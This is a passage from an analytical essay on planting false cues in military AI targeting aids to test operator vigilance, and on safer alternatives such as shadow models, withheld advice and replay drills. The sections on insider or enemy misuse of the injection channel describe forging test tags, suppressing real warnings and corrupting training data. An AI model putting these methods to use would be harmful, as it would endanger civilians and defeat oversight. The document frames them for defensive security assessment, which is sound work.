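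Operators will probably reject a larger share of correct cues while testers are planting errors, because they are being more careful. A rise that lasts for weeks after the planting stops is more worrying, because it suggests that operators have lost trust in the aid. Investigators can check this by asking operators how often they think the aid is wrong, not counting planted errors. If the true figure is one in 1,000 and the typical answer is one in 100, telling operators which errors were planted has not corrected their view of the aid's reliability.

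If people voluntarily report fewer mistakes, they may be hiding them. A small unit would need months of reports to detect such a fall. A drop from 20 reports in one month to 12 in the next could be chance. A drop from 120 in six months to 72 in the next six is very unlikely to be chance, but the crew might be making fewer mistakes. Reports of faults in the aid would help to show whether the crew is hiding mistakes or making fewer, since careful operators have no obvious reason to stop reporting such faults.

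Researchers can ask about trust directly in questionnaires, as Knocton, Hunter and colleagues did after each block of a mine-detection task in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). They should ask about the aid and about commanders separately, because an analyst may trust one and not the other. Someone outside the chain of command should collect the answers anonymously, because a crew that no longer trusts its commanders is unlikely to say so on a form that goes back to them.

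## Whether an enemy or insider could exploit the means of planting cues

To plant false cues, a force needs a channel that can put false information on an operator's screen and have the operator believe it. An enemy who broke into the network, or a disloyal member of the force, could use the same channel for other purposes. This risk would remain even if the testers never made a mistake and every crew accepted the programme.

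### What an attacker could do with the channel

An attacker could insert a false cue that no tester had planned. When a tester labels a grain store as a missile depot, an observer is watching, the software is ready to block the operator's approval, and the operator is later told that the label was false. An attacker's false label would have none of these safeguards, because they cover only the cues in the tester's plan.

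Hiding a real threat could do more damage. An enemy or insider could take a tool that changes the label "bus" to "launcher" and use it to label a real launcher as a bus. They could also use a tool that holds back one warning for a test to hold back every warning. A force could build the channel so that it cannot suppress anything, but the force could then no longer test whether operators notice threats when the aid gives no warning.

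Some of the safeguards could also help an enemy. If software in other offices discards any nomination that carries a hidden test tag, an enemy who learned to attach that tag to real activity could get nominations of that activity discarded. Making the software more reliable at discarding tagged nominations would also make a copied tag more useful to the enemy. A forged reveal could persuade an operator that a real warning was a test, especially if the operator had already received fifty genuine reveals.

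The force could instead give each planted cue its own single-use identifier and have the receiving software check each identifier against a protected list. This would make copying much less useful. But an office that lost its connection to the list would have to either treat planted cues as real or risk discarding real ones.

The test results would also show an enemy which units check least and which of the aid's mistakes they tend to miss. Such figures do leak. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got weapons through US airport checkpoints 95% of the time, according to Slashdot's *US Airport Screeners Missed 95% of Weapons, Explosives In Undercover Tests*. That was an overall figure, but a commander deciding whom to retrain needs results for each unit and type of error, which would help an enemy much more.

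### The airport scanner examined in 2014

The best-known warning about this kind of channel concerns threat image projection, the software that shows airport screeners fictional weapons. Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, security researchers at Qualys, bought a secondhand Rapiscan 522B baggage scanner on eBay and examined its software, which ran on Windows 98 and protected its passwords poorly. They concluded that an intruder could misuse the projection feature to show false images or to hide a real weapon from the screener.

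In Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014), Rios said that in the worst case the operator "doesn't know a threat is in the bag". The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, required what Rios called a "super-dangerous feature" on all its baggage scanners. The researchers had seen no evidence that the scanners were connected to the internet, but Rios thought one malicious insider could do serious harm.

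Rapiscan, the manufacturer, and the TSA disputed the finding. Softpedia's *Security Experts Show How Hackers Can Trick X Ray Machines* reports that Rapiscan said the tested machine had a different controller from those sold to the TSA and had probably been misconfigured. Rapiscan also said that nobody could superimpose arbitrary images on the screen, because an algorithm determined how the system used each image. The researchers replied that they could manipulate the algorithm. The TSA said that it used its own image libraries and settings and that its 522B scanners were not networked, but Softpedia describes the scanners as linked to an internal TSA network.

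Rios wrote in *Pulling the Curtain on Airport Security* (2014), his slides for a conference that August, that the Department of Homeland Security had received all the findings more than six months earlier. One reply he lists was that the software "cannot be hacked or fooled". The department's team for industrial security flaws, ICS-CERT, published an advisory that July, but Dark Reading's *TSA checkpoint systems found exposed on the net* (2014) says it concerned the Itemiser, a machine that detects traces of explosives.

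Rios and McCorkle showed a weakness in one old machine that they owned, but not that anyone could have fooled a scanner at a working checkpoint, where the TSA's own settings might have prevented it. Kaspersky, which hosted their first presentation, calls the attack theoretically possible in *Hacking The Airport Security Scanner* and points out that airports have other layers of security.

A military network should be harder to enter than a scanner bought at auction, but the insider problem applies in much the same way. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Dark Reading that "stuff done in secret gets really shoddy security", and that applies here too. A force has to keep the details of live injection from its crews, so fewer people will be able to notice a flaw.

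### Planted cues that outlast the test

Planted cues can also cause trouble without an attacker, if they stay in the records after everyone has forgotten the test. Physicists have had this problem at LIGO, a pair of US observatories that detect tiny ripples in space called gravitational waves. Staff routinely plant simulated signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. They also used to plant a few "blind" signals without marking them in the data. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes one such exercise, in which the analysts did not know whether any blind signals had been planted, or how many, until they had finished their search.

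*GW070605* (2026) describes what seems to be a blind injection that nobody logged. Search software had picked out a possible pair of colliding neutron stars in data from 5 June 2007. The researchers suspected a badly constructed test signal, but the lists of planted signals showed none within four hours of that time. They found the answer only in non-public recordings of the devices that had moved the mirrors, and concluded that the signal was a malformed blind injection in a single detector.

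A physicist can spend months on a puzzling signal without endangering anyone. If a false "missile depot" stayed in a target database for months, an analyst might have only hours to decide and no independent recording to check it against.

The aid itself may also learn from the false records. Suppose its developer retrains it on 25,000 decisions, including 250 planted errors and 25 natural ones, and that analysts caught 80% of each. The analysts would then have approved 50 planted errors and five natural ones. If the developer treats approvals as correct answers, the aid will learn from eleven times as many approved mistakes as it would have without the test. Fifty examples in 25,000 may have little effect unless most of them repeat the same error, such as identifying a certain kind of bus as a launcher.

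The 200 planted errors that analysts caught cause a different problem. If the tester changed only the label, the analyst's correction is accurate and safe to use as training data. But a developer who counts corrections will think the aid makes eleven times as many mistakes as it does, and may make it too cautious. If the tester pasted a fake launcher into the imagery, the picture is false and does not belong in the training data.

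*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners, warns that inaccurate information in training data can degrade an AI system. It recommends handling user feedback as securely as the original training data and keeping a signed, append-only record of every change to the data.

For planted cues, testers should create the record before the cue appears. It should contain:

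- the aid's original output and what the tester changed
- who approved the change, and which displays received it
- what the operator did, and when the reveal appeared
- every copy that someone later found, and who corrected it

The operator must not see this record during the test, but afterwards the label "planted" should stay attached to the cue wherever the force stores it, because a separate list is easy to lose or overlook. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), LIGO's public data files flag every second in which a listed test signal was active, so that researchers can exclude those seconds or study them. The flags depend on someone having recorded the signal, so the device that plants the cue should also keep its own automatic record.

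Developers should exclude planted cues from retraining, but the force should keep them in its archive. An investigator who later asks why an analyst called a drone crew about a grain store will need to know that the label was false.

### Defences and what they cost

A force could put the means of planting cues in a separate device instead of in the aid's own software. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, describe a similar arrangement at LIGO, where a dedicated laser pushes on a mirror to simulate a signal and a sensor measures what the laser actually did. The control software turns the path for short test signals down to zero when none is running. For a targeting aid, the sensor's equivalent would be a program that compares the aid's original output with what the operator sees and raises an alarm about any difference that no tester had authorised.

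The military would have to buy, maintain and protect the device, which could fail in unexpected ways. At one of LIGO's sites, the system for continuous test signals sometimes cut out, and each sudden stop could disturb the data. Biwer and colleagues never traced the cause. They also report that LIGO planted no blind signals in its first observing run with the upgraded detectors and had no plans to resume the practice.

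Each planted cue could also require a digitally signed authorisation that names the cue, the display and the time, and then expires. Someone who stole an old authorisation could not reuse it. The force would have to protect the signing keys and keep the clocks on its equipment accurate. The expiry should apply only to new cues, because if the reveal expired too, the false cue would stay on the screen.

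Requiring two people to approve each planted cue would stop an insider who acts alone, but it would take time. If each approver spends five minutes on each of the 2,000 cues that ten crews see in 100 days, the two will together spend about 330 hours, more than three times as long as the crews spend on the cues themselves. Approving cues in batches would be quicker, but the second approver might then stop reading them.

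A complete log would help investigators trace misuse, but anyone who stole it would learn which cues were false and which units missed them. The force could store individual results separately from the technical log and delete them once commanders had acted on them.

Security staff also need to know about the tests. The NSA advises that an abrupt, dramatic change in an AI system's data is more likely to be an attack than a gradual change. An elevenfold rise in wrong labels on the first day of testing would look like an attack, and staff who hadn't been told about the tests would waste time investigating it. They also need to be able to check each anomaly against the list of authorised cues, or they may dismiss a real attack as part of the test.

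Physically removing the device between tests is the strongest protection, since an intruder on the network cannot use a disconnected device. But a crew that sees a technician plug it in will know that a test has begun. Removal also suits short bursts of testing much better than widely spaced cues. If an analyst is to see one planted error a week at an unpredictable time, the device must stay connected nearly all year.

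### Whether training modes already carry the risk

Supporters can argue that these dangers are not new, because warships and air defence networks can already display simulated tracks for training. An attacker might misuse that feature whether or not anyone plants false cues in live operations. Some attackers would not need a test feature. Patringenaru (2014) reports in *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners* that researchers altered the software of a different Rapiscan machine, a full-body scanner used at US airports until 2013. The altered software showed the operator an "all-clear" image even when the scanner had detected contraband.

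This argument is strong where the training mode can already put simulated objects on a display in use. But a training mode normally labels those objects as simulated, and live injection requires a way to hide the label. Hiding it would remove one of the few signs that could alert a crew to misuse. Live injection might also give more people access, on more days of the year, to a collection of errors chosen because they fool operators.

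A security assessment should therefore compare the same system with and without the means of planting cues. Independent experts would play an intruder and an insider with a tester's privileges. They would try to insert an unauthorised cue, mark a real threat as a test, read the results and alter the log, then try again after the testers had supposedly disconnected the device. Rios told Dark Reading that the owners of such equipment may not realise that someone has compromised it, so the assessors should also measure how quickly anyone notices.

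A long run of harmless tests would be weak evidence that an enemy or insider could not exploit the means of planting cues. Thousands of successful trials can show that accidental failures are rare, but an attacker looks for the one case in which the protection fails.

The Pentagon's general rules already require some of this work. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) says that weapon systems that use AI must go through the department's full security authorisation, and that a system should be reauthorised if its risks change. Adding a channel for planting false cues would almost certainly change them. If the device that plants the cues is outside the system's approved boundary, the two also need a written agreement about how they connect.

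The guide's suggested protections include separation of duties, approval of changes by two people, protected logs, proof of who did what, and attempts by testers to break in. Most of these are in its list for AI systems in development, and only separation of duties is also in its list for systems in use. Assessors would have to apply the rest to a channel on a live system, and the guide leaves much of that choice to each organisation. In September 2025 the department, now called the Department of War (DoW), announced a new approach to cybersecurity that puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring and on tests based on real threats. This would suit a channel that stays connected for months.

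Security is also cheaper to build in early. Rios said that fixing the problems in the TSA's equipment would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers*. He told eWeek's *Airport Security Not Secure Enough, Researcher Reveals at Black Hat* (2014) that buyers should check the security of devices before buying them. A force that added live injection to an older aid might find that the aid's training mode was already insecure, and would then need to fix it whether or not it planted any cues.

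## Ways to learn the same thing without deceiving crews in operations

An armed force doesn't need to put anything false on a live display to study whether a crew checks its aid. It can examine the aid's real mistakes, compare the aid with a second model, briefly hide the aid's advice, or test the crew where no decision can lead to a strike. It can also have someone else check the most dangerous cues, which prevents harm even if it reveals little about the crew's own checking.

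The examples below use the same crew as before, which reviews 200 cues a day from an aid that gets one in 1,000 wrong.

### Recording what operators look at

If analysts must click to see each image, the software can record which images they opened and for how long, which a log of approvals does not show. An analyst who opened 12 images before approving 200 nominations has stopped checking most of them. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on why people still need their own knowledge when they use AI, suggests measuring how long users spend cross-checking an AI's output and how good their evidence is.

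Psychologists in Berlin have used such records for years. Their volunteers supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while an aid diagnoses its faults. The gauges stay hidden until a volunteer clicks on them, so the researchers know which readings each person saw before accepting a diagnosis.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 engineering students this way, and 11 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

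A click log would therefore show when an analyst never opens the images, but nearly half of the students who made this mistake would have passed that check. Analysts who know about the log can also open images just to have it recorded. Still, logging takes few resources, and a force that has not tried it has a weak case for planting false cues.

### Reviewing the aid's real mistakes

Investigators can compare the aid's outputs with later imagery, reports from the ground and other intelligence to find the cues that turned out to be wrong, then see who caught them. For each wrong cue, they retrieve what the operator saw at the time, because an operator who had no evidence against a cue did not fail to check it.

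This is the only method that directly measures how often crews catch the errors that matter. It can also uncover faults that no test of operators would reveal. For example, an analyst reportedly flagged changes at the Minab school in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

US road safety regulators learned about inattentive drivers in much the same way. According to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes after a series of incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. The regulators did not have to plant false signals, but their evidence came from real crashes, which are much harder to overlook than wrong approvals.

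Reviewers can also trust the aid as much as the operators do, and a review that treats the aid's output as the truth will find no errors. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

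Finding the errors takes a lot of work. In 100 days the crew handles 20,000 cues, about 20 of which are wrong. Rechecking every cue, at three minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. Rechecking a random tenth would take 100 hours and find about two errors.

Reviewers can at least estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose two reviewers independently recheck the same cues. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so if that reviewer finds half of all errors, there are about 20 in total:

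estimated errors = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 errors, which leaves about four that neither noticed. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, for example because they use the same outdated satellite pictures.

Even if reviewers find every error, collecting 100 errors from one crew could take 500 days. A force with ten such crews could collect them in 50 days, but the result would describe the crews as a group rather than any one crew.

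### Comparing the aid with a second model

Reviewers can avoid most of that work by running a second model on the same data in shadow mode, where operators don't see its output. The cues the two models disagree on are the most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the second model disagrees with the aid on 2% of cues, or four a day, and these disagreements include 80% of the aid's errors. In 100 days, an expert would examine 400 disagreements and find about 16 of the aid's 20 errors. This would take 20 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to examine every cue.

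In this example, 24 out of every 25 disagreements are false alarms by the second model, so a disagreement proves nothing until someone resolves it. The expert may be unable to resolve it if the image is poor and nobody can visit the site. The method also misses errors that both models make. If developers trained both on similar pictures, both may label the same fuel tanker a launcher.

Disagreements between the aid and a second model can provide indirect evidence of checking, even before anyone determines which is right. They tend to involve harder images, so an analyst who is really looking should spend longer on them and reject more of the aid's cues. An analyst who spends the same four seconds on each cue, whether or not the models agree, may not be checking. This is only a hint, because a skilled analyst may find some of these images easy even if the second model does not.

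Shadow mode has its own moral problem. Suppose the second model labels a supposed missile depot as a grain store, and the testers say nothing because they want to see whether the analyst catches it. They would be withholding a warning about a possible attack on civilians. The software should send the disagreement to a supervisor as soon as the analyst has decided, and well before any strike. The testers still learn what the analyst did, and the second model becomes an extra safeguard.

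### Hiding the aid's advice until the operator answers

The software can hide the aid's label on a random share of low-risk cues until the analyst has recorded a judgment. It then shows the label and lets the analyst change the answer. The display marks the label as hidden, so nothing on it is false. The West Point survey used nearly the same sequence.

With five such cues a day, a tester would have 500 first answers in 100 days. If the analyst got 92% of them right, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall to 85% later in the year. Such a fall might mean that the analyst was losing the skill needed to check the aid.

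Such losses are plausible. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* discusses whether people's skills can decay in this way without their noticing. It cites research in which information from automated systems changed where users looked and led them to cross-check less often.

The method also shows how strongly the aid influences the analyst, but this influence is harder to interpret. The analyst's first answer would differ from the aid's on about 40 of the 500 cues, and the aid would be wrong in perhaps one of those cases or none. An analyst who switched to the aid's answer all 40 times would therefore almost always be right, but the results would not show whether the analyst had reconsidered the image or simply deferred to the aid.

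Hiding the label at first forces the analyst to look, which is what a commander fears the analyst has stopped doing. The method therefore can't show what the analyst does when the label is visible from the start. The main practical drawback is delay. An extra two minutes on each of five nominations adds ten minutes a day, which is fine for strikes two days away, but a crew under missile attack should never have to wait for its aid.

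### Meeting failures in training

Trainers can also plant errors in a simulator, to improve crews' checking as well as measure it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the spacecraft simulation in Berlin.

In an early experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, an automated aid gave some volunteers wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the gauges more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

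Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, an aid that misses faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

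The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault until the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The experienced group had also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. Each group had only about a dozen people, so these figures are imprecise, and 18% is probably two people.

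When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well. The warned students seem to have learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training.

Training in which the aid missed faults did not protect students from wrong diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. So people seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. An analyst who has practised rejecting wrong labels may still not search for launchers that the aid leaves unflagged, so a refresher should include both kinds of failure.

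Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session itself were less likely to accept another at the end: 4.5% did, compared with 20.4% of students who had not met one before. Among those who worked for the full two hours, students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others checked 92.0%. This difference lasted throughout the session, even though the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses between the two wrong ones. Over the same period, the first group's trust in the aid recovered somewhat but never reached the other group's level.

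The researchers had also expected more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but they found no significant difference between students who had seen five and those who had seen 20. Two hours may be too short to show an effect, and an analyst gets more than 20 correct labels early in a shift.

It is unclear how long the benefit of training lasts. In a separate experiment, 45 people trained on a similar simulation and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults were still very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. A force could not assume from this evidence that refresher training would still work two months later.

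A military could measure how long the effect of training lasts by testing separate groups of analysts one week, one month and three months afterward. Each analyst could give only one reliable result, because the first failure changes how people treat the next. Each group would need about 65 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 20.4% and 4.5%. The trial would be large, with about 390 analysts in trained and untrained groups at the three intervals, but it could be run safely outside live operations.

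Simulator refreshers take analysts away from real work for perhaps half a day. They involve little deception, since everyone knows the aid will sometimes be wrong. The catch rate therefore shows what analysts can do when they expect errors.

### Replaying yesterday's cues

Testers can make the task more realistic by replaying real cues with a few labels changed. The analysts work on computers with no connection to the live system, and the software never saves their approvals to a target list, so no action can follow from a mistake. Testers should use another crew's cues, because analysts may remember their own.

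Choosing realistic errors is easier here than on a live display. Testers can reuse the aid's past mistakes or find new ones with software that searches for inputs that make an AI model fail. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends such searches in a guidebook on testing AI during development, because average performance can hide much worse performance on particular inputs. It intends the results for engineers, but testers could use the same inputs to check whether a crew notices when its aid makes a real mistake.

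Researchers can use recorded images to test whether people check an automated aid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

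The experiment put no patient at risk, but it did deceive the radiologists about the product. The review warns that the experiment's figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A military replay would not need to deceive crews in this way, because testers could announce that some labels will be wrong and keep only their number and position secret.

Analysts who know a replay is a test will probably check more carefully than they do at work. The breast screening study found a similar gap between ordinary work and a separate test session. Testers can reduce the problem by making replays long and errors rare, but then results accumulate slowly. A monthly replay of 100 cues, two of them wrongly labeled, takes a crew about five hours and yields 24 results a year. Ten crews would produce 100 results in five months.

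Replay suits analysts, who work with stored images. An air defence crew needs moving tracks, radio contact with others and its own consoles, so an announced drill on operational equipment is a better test. The equipment marks the simulated tracks. The drill can show whether the crew can spot a wrong label, whom it tells, and how long a correction takes to reach the launcher. Someone else has to watch for real threats during the drill, and the marks must reliably distinguish simulated tracks from real ones.

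### Having someone else check

An independent second review is mainly a safeguard. A second analyst examines the most consequential cues, such as nominations near homes or schools, without seeing the aid's label or the first analyst's decision.

In the earlier worked example, a crew without planted errors caught 44% of natural errors. If a second reviewer independently catches 44% too, the pair will miss about 31% (0.56 × 0.56) and catch 69%. A second reviewer who sees that the aid and a colleague have both approved the cue may defer to them, which could undo most of the gain. If that reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first analyst missed, the total rises only to about 50%.

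Two people working from the same outdated information, as reviewers may have done at Minab, are not independent either. A second reviewer needs newer or different evidence and may have to wait for a drone or satellite to collect it.

As a measurement, the method is very slow. If the second analyst examines 20 cues a day and errors are no more common among them than elsewhere, there will be one wrong cue every 50 days on average. At three minutes per cue, the work takes an hour a day, but a second look at the 1,000 or more targets from the first day of the war with Iran would have taken at least 50 hours.

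### What US rules require after fielding

US policy already requires the armed services to keep testing AI after they start using it. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It says testing "must extend into operations and sustainment". Testers must also evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors", which is close to testing whether operators catch the aid's errors.

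The manual requires several things that would support the methods above:

- Testers must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, which would help investigators review natural errors.
- Programmes need a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system must be tested again.
- Testers must combine live systems with simulation so that they can explore failures safely, and the test strategy must include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions.

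The manual also gives differential testing as an example of a modern method. Testers compare the outputs of similar systems and treat disagreements as signs of a fault, as in shadow mode. The manual includes no instruction to hide an aid's advice or plant false cues for operators, so a force could satisfy it without live injection. It does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which is a large gap.

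Other official documents share the aim but do not settle how to measure human-AI teamwork. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office says that systems that keep changing need testing and assessment that continue after fielding. The February 2025 guidebook also says test plans should include ways to evaluate how people and AI work together. But the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes its measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

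As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO. GAO had recommended a more iterative approach built around digital twins, which are detailed software models of real systems. Such models would make refreshers and drills more realistic.

In Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, Congress also created a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the next defence act proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.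 If the programme included wrong cues that operators caught in time, reviewers would have a much better record of natural errors.

Pressure to field AI quickly works against these alternatives. Testing and certification are among the areas where the Pentagon wants to remove "blockers" under its January 2026 AI strategy, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute, presumably including parts of the testing manual, which is department policy. A commander whose programme has skipped ordinary testing after fielding would have little excuse for starting with planted errors on a live display.

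### How the methods compare

The table below shows how long one crew with 200 cues a day would need to collect 100 results on wrong cues, except where it gives another measure. The times assume the error rates used above.

| Method | Realism | Direct evidence of checking | Time to a usable estimate | Risk to operations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live injection at 1% | High, but extra errors change behaviour | Yes | 50 days | A false cue may escape | Yes |
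| Review of natural errors | Full | Yes, for errors that reviewers find | 500 days or more | None added | None |
| Shadow mode | Full | Only after an expert confirms the error | About 625 days; 100 days for 400 disagreements | Low if supervisors see disagreements in time | None |
| Withholding | High, but operators must look | No; shows skill and influence | 100 days for 500 judgments | Slight delay | None |
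| Simulator refreshers | Low to moderate | Yes, in training | One clean result per person per session | Analysts leave real work | Little |
| Labelled drills and replay | Moderate | Yes, when operators expect errors | About four years with a monthly replay; five months for ten crews | None from isolated replay; some from drills on live equipment | Little |
| Independent second review | Full | Little | Many years | Slower decisions | None |

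Live injection is by far the fastest way to get direct evidence about one crew. It loses much of that advantage if a force needs to know only how its crews perform as a group, because ten crews accumulate natural errors and replay results ten times as fast as one.

### A programme for one crew

The crew could combine these methods to offset each one's weaknesses. The software would record which images analysts open. A second model would run in shadow mode, and an expert would resolve its four disagreements a day. Analysts would judge five low-risk cues a day before seeing the aid's label, and a second reviewer would check the 20 most consequential cues. Each month the crew would replay 100 of another crew's cues, two of them wrongly labeled. Every three months, each analyst would have a half-day refresher that includes wrong labels and missed objects.

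The crew would meet about 73 natural errors in a year, and the expert would find about 58 of them. If analysts had caught half of those 58, their estimated catch rate would be 50 percent, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. An estimate from 100 planted errors would be more precise, but this one comes from the aid's own mistakes during ordinary work. The true catch rate could still be lower, since the errors that the second model and the expert miss may also be the hardest for analysts to find.

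The results would also help a commander decide what to do. If analysts caught 90% of the errors in replays but only 40% of the natural errors in operations, they would seem able to check but not to be doing so, perhaps because they had too many cues to review. The commander should then look at their workload before ordering more training. If they did badly on both, and their unaided judgments were getting worse, they would probably need training. If the log showed that they rarely opened the imagery, the commander could act on that within a week.

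The daily work would take about 80 minutes, or 500 hours a year. Replays would add 60 hours and refreshers for five analysts another 80, for a total of about 640. On the earlier assumptions, live injection would take about 535 hours a year, including the approvers' time and the additional needless challenges. The combined programme would therefore take about 105 hours more, and the second model would be an additional expense. However, more than half of the programme's hours would go to a second review that could itself stop a wrongful strike.

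The programme would reveal much less about this crew if the aid were more accurate. If only one cue in 10,000 were wrong, the expert would find about six natural errors a year. Ten crews would provide about 58, enough to estimate roughly how the force performs but not to identify a crew that had stopped checking. The click log would show whether analysts had stopped opening images, but not whether they opened them without noticing that the cue was wrong.

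The programme would also reveal little about an air defence crew with ten seconds to decide. Real errors may be years apart, nobody can safely hide the aid's advice during an attack, and there is no time for a second reviewer. Drills can show that such a crew can reject a wrong track when it expects one, but not what it would do at four in the morning, after months of correct warnings, with a track it believed was real.
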